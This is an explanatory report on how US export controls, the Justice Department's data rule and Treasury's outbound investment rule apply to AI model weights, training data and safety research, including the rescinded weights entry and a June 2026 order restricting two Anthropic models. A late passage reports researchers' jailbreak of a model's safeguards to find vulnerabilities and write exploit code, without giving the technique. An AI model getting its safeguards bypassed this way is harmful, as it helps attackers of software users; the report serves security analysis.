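# Model weights and training data as controlled assets: export controls, data-transfer rules and outbound investment rules

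## What is being controlled, and the three kinds of rule that might control it

Export controls are laws that ban the sale of goods and know-how to other countries or require a license for it. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most advanced computer chips away from China, largely because those chips train and run artificial intelligence. Two newer sets of US rules took effect in 2025. One limits the personal data Americans may pass to rival states, and the other limits the money they may invest in certain foreign technology companies.

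Chips are physical objects that officials can inspect, count and seize. But much of the value of an AI system lies in information: the numbers a model learns in training, the data developers trained it on, and the research that went into making it work safely. In January 2025, the US government first tried to license the export of a trained model. Since then, it has been a practical question whether rules written for goods, personal records and capital can also control this information.

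### Weights, data and safety research

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of arithmetic operations on whatever the user types in. Engineers choose the operations and their order (the model's architecture), but the outputs are meaningless until the model is trained. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls on civilian goods, describes training in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that put models on the export list. Developers feed in large quantities of data, and an algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts numbers inside the program so that some operations count more heavily than others. Those numbers are the model weights.

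In the smallest case, one unit of a model takes two inputs and computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The engineer picks the form of the sum, and training finds the weights w₁ and w₂. Each training step moves every weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error, to w − η·∂L/∂w, where L measures the error and η sets the size of the step. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. RAND, a US research organization, defines weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. Most of the expense of making a model goes into finding them. As BIS noted, architectures and supporting code are often public, or outsiders can work them out far more easily than they could train a new set of weights. Someone who obtains the weights can skip the training, and needs many fewer chips to run the model than it took to make it.

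Training data is the material developers use to train a model, which for a language model is mostly text and computer code. Fine-tuning data consists of examples, usually far fewer, that developers use afterwards to adjust the trained model's behavior or skills. These might be questions paired with good answers, or pairs of answers with a note of which one a human reader preferred. A fine-tuning set can be expensive even when it is small, because experts often have to write it. It can also be much more sensitive than data scraped from the public web, for instance when a hospital builds it from patient records.

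Safety research is harder to define. It aims to make models behave as their developers and users intend, and to test whether they do. Its product may be an idea, a paper, code, a set of dangerous test questions, or the weights of a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. The closest thing to a definition for control purposes is in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how laboratories could protect their methods. The study uses "algorithmic insights" to mean techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding weights and raw datasets.

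Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the examples Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give, shows why safety research is an awkward legal category. In this method, people compare pairs of model outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and developers then train the main model to score well on that prediction. Researchers use the method to make models follow human intentions, but it also makes them much better products. They argue that an adversary who had stolen the method before publication would have gained no working model but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. An official who wanted to control capabilities research but not safety research would have to classify the method as one or the other, and there are good reasons for either choice.

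Developers also differ in what they release. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own or rented servers and sells access through an app or an interface that other programs can call (an API). With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and alter them, though many developers keep the training data private. The choice to publish weights matters a great deal for the law because it is irreversible. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. BIS left open-weight models out of its 2025 licensing requirement.

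### How these assets differ from a chip

Most of what export officials do with chips depends on a chip being in only one place at a time. In the 2025 rule, BIS could set a quota of computing power for each of a large group of countries because a chip sold to one buyer is unavailable to others. Approved data centers were to report twice a year how many chips they held and where. A quota of this kind makes no sense for weights, because anyone who holds the file can copy it at almost no cost, and neither a sale nor a theft leaves the original owner with fewer copies.

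The file can also cross a border without a shipment. BIS warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", and considered the risk of diversion greater for weights than for chips. That slightly overstates the speed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second moves in about 27 minutes. The delay hardly matters to a customs service, but the file's size does give the owner some protection, and BIS relied on this in its security conditions for foreign storage. The operative text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), would have required a data center to limit the output of every interface that led to the weights, with stricter terms wherever someone could extract the whole file in six months or less. For the two-terabyte file, that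 cutoff is roughly 130 kilobytes per second.

A good research idea may fit into a few sentences, and participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call. The same team notes that an owner can gather weights onto a few secured servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Weights are therefore probably the easiest of these assets to control, and research is the hardest. The difficulty of controlling data sets varies with their size and with how many contractors handle them.

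### Three US regimes

The oldest and broadest of the regimes is export control. Congress gave it its present basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the president to regulate exports and directs him to act mainly through the Commerce Department. BIS does the work under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its main instrument is the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a classification number (ECCN) and a set of destinations that require a license. The system was built for dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology with military uses, and it assumes an identifiable thing that someone sends to someone else. Closed weights above a certain level of training compute had their own entry, ECCN 4E091, from January 2025 until November 2026, but only on paper: Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and GAO's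 *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the auditor that works for Congress, confirmed a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. (Readers of the newest BIS documents will find "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where older ones have "AI". An executive order changed the term.)

The Justice Department's National Security Division runs the Data Security Program. Its legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency, and an executive order that President Biden signed in February 2024. The department designed the program to close a gap that let hostile governments buy Americans' health, location or financial records on the open market and use them for espionage or blackmail. In explaining the program, the department discusses AI mostly as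 a tool for analyzing such records, though in one passage it says the records could help China build AI. The rule covers personal data, which some training sets contain, but not training data as such.

The Treasury Department runs the outbound investment rule, which grew out of another emergency-powers order, Executive Order 14105. The rule bars US persons from making certain investments in China-linked companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and requires them to notify Treasury of others. It controls capital, so it can apply even if no file moves. In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into statute with the COINS Act, which also extends it to more countries and technologies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the existing rule stays in force until Treasury issues new regulations, which are due by March 2027.

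### Four questions to put to any such rule

Whether one of these regimes applies to a transaction depends on what object the rule covers, what event triggers it, which recipients count, and what is exempt. These are separate questions, and a rule can fail to apply on any of them. For example, the triggering event may not occur. BIS has long counted making software available for download abroad as an export. But according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), it has historically not counted it as an export when a foreigner uses software on a US server and receives no code. Under that reading, a customer could use a listed model from a country to which nobody could lawfully send its weights.

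Recipients are hard to classify because companies have owners and subsidiaries. For advanced chips, BIS looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Justice Department's rule covers a foreign entity if a country of concern, or a person the rule already covers, owns 50 percent or more of it. The rule also covers individuals who live mainly in such a country. In September 2025 BIS tried to extend its blacklists to affiliates of listed companies, but then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension to January 10, 2027.

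In a hypothetical deal in December 2026, an American fund buys a stake in a Shanghai AI company. As part of the deal, an American partner sends the company three files: the weights of a strong closed model, a fine-tuning set made from 12,000 American patients' records, and an unpublished paper on detecting deception in models.

- The stake is a matter for Treasury, which will bar it, require notice or ignore it depending on what the Shanghai company develops.
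- The medical records are the clearest case. They exceed the Justice Department's threshold of 10,000 people for health data, the recipient is a Chinese company, and removing the patients' names changes nothing. The transfer is illegal without a license.
- The weights no longer appear on the Commerce Control List, so BIS would have to object to the particular recipient or to what it plans to do with them.
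- The paper is know-how that no entry on the list names, and if its authors had first posted it online for anyone to read, the export rules would not apply to it at all.

The file that cost the most to make is thus subject to a much vaguer rule than the medical records.

| | Export controls (BIS) | Data Security Program (Justice) | Outbound investment rule (Treasury) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Goods, software and technology; strictest for items on the Commerce Control List | Six types of sensitive personal data above set volumes; government-related data in any amount | Investments in companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI |
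| Event | Export, reexport from one foreign country to another, or transfer within one | Sale of data, or a vendor, employment or investment agreement that gives access to it | An investment by a US person, or a US person's knowing direction of a foreign one |
| Recipients | Vary by item: destination, headquarters, blacklisted companies | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, with entities and people tied to them | Companies linked to China, including Hong Kong and Macau; the COINS Act adds the other five countries |
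| Exempt | Published material, including open weights | Public data, personal communications, research without payment, many routine business transfers | Certain publicly traded securities, some passive fund stakes, full buyouts |

### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- January 2, 2025: Treasury's outbound investment rule takes effect.
- January 8, 2025: The Justice Department publishes the Data Security Program rule.
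- January 13, 2025: BIS's AI Diffusion Rule takes effect and creates ECCN 4E091 for closed model weights, with compliance due on May 15.
- April 8, 2025: The Data Security Program takes effect.
- May 13, 2025: Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and plans to rescind it.
- September 30, 2025: BIS extends its end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed companies.
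- October 6, 2025: The audit and due-diligence duties of the Data Security Program begin.
- November 10, 2025: BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year.
- December 18, 2025: President Trump signs the COINS Act.
- May 12, 2026: GAO decides that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.
- June 2026: The US government orders a halt to foreign access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic.
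- June 30, 2026: The government lifts that order.
- November 9, 2026: BIS extends the suspension of the affiliates rule.
- November 15, 2026: BIS (2026) announces a rule on remote access to advanced chips.
- November 19, 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records, removes ECCN 4E091 from the list.

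## Model weights as a listed export item

The Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. The entry is still the US government's only detailed definition of a controlled model, and anyone who tried to write another would face most of the same difficulties.

### How an item gets onto the list

Congress exempted export control rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first, so BIS can add an item to the list by publishing a rule. For model weights, BIS spent about a year on the question with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. It then issued the rule and invited comments until May 15, 2025, the day exporters had to start complying.

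An entry lists the item, the reasons for controlling it and any exceptions, and the reasons determine which destinations need a license. In the code 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (A would be equipment and D software). If an item falls under US jurisdiction but matches no entry, it goes into a residual category called EAR99, and exporters can send it to most places without a license.

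### Technology or software

The EAR define software as programs that a computer can execute, and technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Weights fit neither definition well. A weights file contains numbers that a separate program reads, not instructions. It is hardly know-how in the ordinary sense either, since an engineer who studied the numbers would learn very little about how to build another model. BIS called AI models "software programs" in the preamble to the rule but listed their weights as technology.

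US law treats giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology or source code, but not compiled software, as an export to that person's country (a deemed export). Because BIS listed model weights as technology, the rule covered foreign staff at US laboratories, and BIS had to exempt permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A Chinese engineer permanently employed by a US developer could keep working with the weights, but a visiting academic from China would have needed a license.

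The list already contained another way of handling such an item, which is to treat it like equipment. In a note to the entry on encryption software, BIS explains that it treats this software that way because it controls it for its "functional capacity" and not for its informational value. This seems to describe weights better, since almost all their value lies in what they do when run. The distinction could also matter if a developer challenged a licensing rule as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way.

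### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, where parameters meant every value the model learned in training. It did not cover architecture, code or training data.

BIS justified the control by citing assessments from the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could be misused to help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and strengthen foreign militaries. Developers of the strongest models build in safeguards against such uses, but someone with the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. BIS also argued that a single diversion could be disastrous, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might permanently keep the model's full abilities.

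Training compute served as a proxy for these abilities. BIS saw a general consensus among researchers that, for a given architecture, more compute means better performance. Compute is also more practical than any test of what a model can do, because developers set a compute budget before training starts, so an exporter would know early whether it was likely to need a license. BIS put the line at 10²⁶ because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers also offered models of that size, so controlling those weights would have achieved nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models to lower the barriers to misuse significantly.

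The entry came with instructions for counting training operations. For one fully connected layer with N weights, each training example takes 2N operations on the forward pass, which produces the model's output, and 4N on the backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights. Training on D examples therefore takes 6ND operations. The same formula gives a rough total for a language model if D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text and every weight is used to process every token. A model with a trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning and any other later training count toward the total, but collecting and cleaning the data does not.

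BIS anticipated that a developer might split the work between two models. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by another model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train that model too. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of them on private text written by its closed flagship model, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model then counts as at least 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the control threshold.

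Covering distilled models closed a loophole, since distillation can pass on a strong model's skills with relatively little compute. But on a literal reading, the rule also covered products that seem harmless. A developer that distilled its flagship into a weak model for mobile phones, and shipped the weights inside an app without publishing them, would have needed a license or an exception for every country where it sold the app.

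### What the entry left out

Published weights were outside the control regardless of the model's size, because the EAR do not apply to published material. BIS chose not to try to change this "for now". It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, citing small research groups that study safety and small companies that build translation tools. It also noted that no open model was then known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A US developer could therefore lawfully post its strongest model for anyone to download, but it needed a license, which BIS would presumably refuse, to sell the same file to a bank in Warsaw.

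BIS also wanted to exempt closed models that were weaker than the best open model, reasoning that no one would have much reason to steal them. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open model. Capability was judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. BIS specified that this threshold should not fall when algorithms improve, so it could only rise. Exporters could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a testing body within Commerce) and the Energy Department, or they could ask BIS to decide.

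For a closed model that a developer trained from scratch, the whole test was therefore whether its total C satisfied

C ≥ max(10²⁶, T).

Models built on published weights got a more generous test, since users of open models often need to train them further. Such a model stayed uncontrolled unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 percent of T. BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in the preamble, but the entry is binding. The cross-reference to T is loosely worded, and a lawyer could perhaps read the 25 percent as a share of the model's own training. The reading in terms of T fits better, because 2.5 × 10²⁵ is exactly 25 percent of 10²⁶.

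### Three models through the test

If the best open model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and no published method could match it with fewer, T would be 2 × 10²⁶.

- Model A is closed and took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. This exceeds both 10²⁶ and T, so the entry covers its weights.
- Model B is closed and took 10²⁶ operations. It meets the basic threshold, but it took fewer operations than T, so the entry does not cover it.
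- Model C is the open model itself after a company has trained it further on private data, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and kept the new weights secret. The limit for additional training is a quarter of T, or 5 × 10²⁵. The company is below it, and the entry does not cover model C.

Whether the entry covers models B and C depends on how the open model was developed. If its developers had used a better method to surpass model B with only 6 × 10²⁵ operations, T would be 6 × 10²⁵. Model B would then have used more operations than T, so the entry would cover it even though anyone could download a more powerful model. That contradicts BIS's aim of excluding from control closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The entry compared the number of training operations, which is a poor guide to capability when one developer is much more efficient than another.

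For model C, a T of 6 × 10²⁵ would lower the limit on additional training to 2.5 × 10²⁵, which the company would exceed. The entry would still not cover the model, because its total of 9 × 10²⁵ is under the basic threshold. If the company had started from a slightly larger open model, say one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same fine-tuning run would have produced a controlled item.

### Who could receive listed weights

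BIS required a license to export the weights to any destination, including Canada and Britain, but made an exception for recipients headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners. The partners included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten of the 27 EU members. Under the exception, a recipient could store the weights in any facility that met a set of security conditions, except in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

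Everyone else faced a presumption of denial. The same rule was much less strict about chips, giving most other countries a quota and a presumption of approval within it. The test for weights depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters, and only secondarily on where the file would be. For example, an American company could store weights in Mumbai without a license, but an Indian company needed one to receive them in London.

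The security conditions for storing weights were strict and unusually specific. The data center had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Weights had to be stored on devices that no other organization used. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to prevent anyone who had worked for the government or armed forces of an embargoed country from entering unescorted, and to apply extra scrutiny to anyone who had worked for its companies. BIS gave operators until January 15, 2026, to meet these conditions.

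These conditions were probably the most useful part of the model-weight control. BIS itself observed that developers hold their most advanced closed weights closely, so there was little open trade for a license requirement to stop, and such a requirement does not stop theft. The conditions would at least have made theft harder at foreign sites, but BIS imposed them as terms of export, so they did not protect copies that a developer kept in the United States.

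### Weights made abroad, and cloud customers

BIS also controlled weights that foreign developers trained on American chips. It did this with a foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to claim jurisdiction over foreign items made with its technology or equipment. BIS treated a data center as a plant and its advanced chips as a "major component" of that plant. If the chips were subject to the EAR, any 4E091 weights produced there were too. BIS argued that no one could train above 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips and that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with US technology.

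For example, if a French company had trained a closed model near Paris on Nvidia chips and sold a copy to an Indian bank, the sale would have needed a US license, with a presumption of denial, even though the file never entered the United States. Further fine-tuning on chips outside US jurisdiction would not have changed this. BIS probably could not have enforced the rule regularly, because it would first have had to learn of a file transfer between two foreign companies.

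Cloud computing can let model weights leave the country without the cloud provider exporting them. A US provider might train a model in Virginia for the American subsidiary of a Saudi company, then hand over the weights. That handover is not an export because it happens inside the country, but the subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent company abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by adding an item to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that oblige an exporter to ask questions. The provider had to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. BIS added that a provider that did neither might have aided and abetted a violation.

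The warning did not bar providers from doing the work. However, data center operators that wanted BIS's advance approval to receive chips in bulk had to agree to get permission before training a 4E091 model for a company from outside the 19 listed places, or at a site outside them. They could still fine-tune such a model within the 25 percent limit and sell access to it through an API. BIS imposed no new limits on API access anywhere, because it wanted foreign users to benefit from the models while the weights stayed where they were.

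### How the threshold ages

The entry did not depend on a single fixed number, which was a strength, but every change over time would have narrowed the control. As developers used more compute to improve open models, T would have risen. At a T of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, all closed models below that figure would have dropped out, and companies building on open models could have added up to 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. The license requirement would then have applied only to models between the best open model and the best closed one. If the best open model had caught up completely, the entry would have covered almost no models. BIS intended this, and the logic is sound if one accepts that published weights will stay free of controls.

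Better training methods weaken the control in a way that is harder to defend. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in the first year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in the second and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in the third. The ability that worried the government in January 2025 would then be available in closed models that need no license, even if no open model had it. Nothing in the entry lowered the threshold as training became more efficient. BIS could have lowered it by amending the rule, but would have had to do so repeatedly.

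Capability that comes from sources other than pretraining raises further difficulties, and the entry dealt with some of them. Reinforcement learning and other kinds of post-training counted in full. Where a model learns from its own attempts, the compute spent on generating those attempts probably counted as well, since BIS treated different versions of a model as a single source of generated data. Two things were missing from the count:

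- Compute that a user spends when running the model, for instance to let it reason for longer or to run many copies together, is not training at all.
- Data quality did not matter, because collecting and curating data added nothing to the total. A small set of expert-written examples might greatly improve a model's skill in chemistry at a cost of almost no operations.

BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might become available and said it would consider them. The obvious candidate is a direct test of dangerous abilities, which would probably track the actual risk better than a count of operations. But the result would come only after training, would depend on who ran the test, and would be much easier to dispute. These are serious drawbacks for a rule that carries legal penalties, so the case for some kind of compute threshold as a first filter still seems fairly good.

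### From non-enforcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule. According to GAO, Commerce called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation. Morrison Foerster adds that industry and allied governments had protested. The dispute was probably mostly about the quotas on chips, which affected far more companies than the entry on weights did. The reasons GAO quotes include no specific objection to controlling weights.

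Commerce made the announcement in a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation. In the web version, Commerce wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF it wrote that it had "initiated" one. When GAO asked, Commerce said that it had initiated a rescission and confirmed that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested GAO's opinion in November 2025, according to a client alert by the law firm Pillsbury.

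The legal issue was whether Commerce should have sent its decision to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to strike it down using fast-track procedures. GAO found that Commerce did not yet have to submit the planned rescission, but did have to submit the order not to enforce, because the order applied to every exporter, governed future conduct and carried out a policy. Commerce objected that the order was not a final action under the test federal courts use. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party may sue and has no bearing on Congress's right to review agency rules. Commerce also argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion, but GAO found that the order had in practice suspended the licensing requirements for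 everyone.

GAO's decision of May 12, 2026 did not force BIS to start enforcing the rule, and BIS did not do so. Warren had the text printed in the Congressional Record. The decision confirmed that exporters were subject to a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute. It also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item when one knows that it has been or is about to be exported illegally.

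A developer that sent the weights of model A to a Brazilian customer in August 2025 without a license would have broken the rule as written. Its defense that it relied on the press release looks strong, but a later administration would have until August 2030 to challenge it. Repealing a regulation does not normally erase violations committed while it was in force, so the formal repeal may not have entirely removed the developer's legal risk. In June 2026 the government restricted the two Anthropic models by direct order, without reviving the entry.

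BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that introduced a license for chips in data centers serving Chinese companies. BIS noted that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and described the rescission as something it had "announced" in May 2025, wording that Commerce had rejected in its reply to GAO. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept a few parts of the old rule that concern chips, such as a license exception for chip manufacturing. BIS removed ECCN 4E091, and the firm mentions no new control on weights in its account of the changes.

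### What still applies to weights

No other entry on the list describes model weights as such, so the weights of a general-purpose closed model now appear to fall under EAR99. The foreign direct product rule for weights covered only 4E091 items, so it no longer applies to anything. The French company in the earlier example can sell its model to the Indian bank without US government permission.

Some specialized models might still match an older entry. One paragraph of ECCN 4E001 covers technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software that defeats a computer's defenses, with exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. If a developer trained a model specifically to write such software, BIS could argue that this paragraph covers its weights. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking.

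Control of EAR99 items depends on the recipient and the purpose. Exporters need a license to send these items to Cuba, Iran or North Korea, or to the military-intelligence services of China and several other countries. They usually need one for companies on the Entity List, BIS's main blacklist. They also need one if they know that the recipient will use the item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. BIS can also inform a company that a specific transaction requires a license. For China, the rule on ordinary military users has covered only a specified set of listed items, so EAR99 weights are probably outside it, unless the military body is also on the Entity List.

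The table compares the two regimes for the weights of model A, assuming that its developer is American.

| Recipient | Under the January 2025 rule, had BIS enforced it | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French company with a secure data center in Paris | No license | No license |
| US cloud company with a secure data center in São Paulo | No license | No license |
| Brazilian bank in São Paulo | License, presumption of denial | No license |
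| Shanghai company on no US blacklist | License, presumption of denial | No license, unless the exporter knows of a prohibited use |
| Chinese company on the Entity List | License, presumption of denial | License in most cases |
| Chinese military-intelligence service | License, presumption of denial | License |

The repeal matters most to national security in the case of the Shanghai company. Under the 2025 rule, the exporter would have needed to apply for a license whatever it knew about the buyer. Now the exporter has to find out who the buyer is and what it intends to do, and a buyer with something to hide can give reassuring answers. After the sale, the buyer can copy the file to anyone. US law still requires a license for a retransfer to a blacklisted company, but BIS has no practical way to detect the transfer.

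## When access counts as an export

A foreign company can use a model without having a copy of it, and can train one without owning chips. Suppose a company in Shanghai wants a strong language model. It could get the weights from a US developer and run them on its own machines. It could open an account with the developer and send prompts to a model on a server in Oregon, receiving the answers while the weights stay there. Or it could rent chips in a Malaysian data center, upload its own data and code, train a model there and download the result. US export law has treated these three cases very differently, though news reports tend to describe them all as China getting access to American AI.

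| Event | What the foreign party gets | Traditional view of BIS | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US developer sends weights abroad | A copy it can run, alter and pass on | An export | License needed only for some recipients and purposes |
| A foreigner uses a model on a US server | Answers to prompts | Not an export | No general rule; Commerce required a license for two models in June 2026 |
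| A foreigner rents chips in a third country | The weights of a model it trained itself | Not an export | License for the chips, above a threshold, if the customer is tied to China or certain other states |

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse and close a user's account, but cannot do either once someone else has the weights. The lasting effects of renting chips are much closer to those of receiving weights than to those of using an API. The renter keeps the model it trains, and the owner of the chips cannot control what happens to it afterwards.

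### The opinions on remote computing

Companies can ask BIS how the export rules apply to their business, and BIS publishes some of its answers as advisory opinions. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Customers of such a service receive the results of a computation but no hardware or code. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, the position on hosted software applied only if the foreign user could not download the software and did not receive any code, software license key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown's client alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists a third opinion, from 2011, and notes that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Much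 of the cloud industry relied on these opinions.

The opinions became awkward once the chip controls of October 2022 took effect, because a Chinese company that could no longer buy the chips could still rent them. A year later, BIS said it was "concerned" about this and was considering a response. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a May 2025 article in The National Law Review, interprets that statement as an acknowledgment that the existing rules did not cover rented computing. It concludes that with the AI Diffusion Rule gone, no US export control would restrict such rentals.

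On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, wherever the subsidiary is, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. (Country Group D:5 is the list of states under a US arms embargo, including China.) For a while, this made the different treatment of sales and rentals even odder, because selling a server to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary required a license, but a Malaysian operator could rent the same server to that subsidiary without one.

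In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would change this by giving BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. That seems right, but a bill passed by one chamber is weak evidence of what an existing statute means, since legislators sometimes act only to remove doubt. The opinions are better evidence, because BIS wrote them and left them in place for 17 years.

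### Exports that never leave the country

Whether access counts as a deemed export depends on whether it is a "release". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that a release to a foreign person is treated as an export to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. A "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the US. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

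BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item may not be enough, and the ability to access technology is not itself a release. Under this definition, an employee who works directly with model weights has probably received a release of technology. A chatbot user sees no weights, architecture or source code, so it is difficult to say what technology the developer has revealed to them.

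### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, particularly against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick required an individual license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including deemed exports. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government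 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including American customers.

#### The security finding

The letter gave no reasons, so the public account of the security finding comes from officials and Anthropic, whose accounts conflict. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had reported a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this and Anthropic's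 claim that the technique exposed only a few minor software flaws. An official gave Axios a somewhat different reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That would be a reason to delay any equally capable model, with or without a jailbreak.

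After the dispute ended, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also reported that when it ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried reproduced the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check the claim. The government has not published anything comparable. If Anthropic is right, anything the order kept from China was already available from a Chinese company.

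The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and when members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers who tested both the original and the improved safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards may not be strong enough for a model this capable, but nobody in government has publicly made that argument in any detail.

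#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach a military-intelligence service in China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. BIS had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

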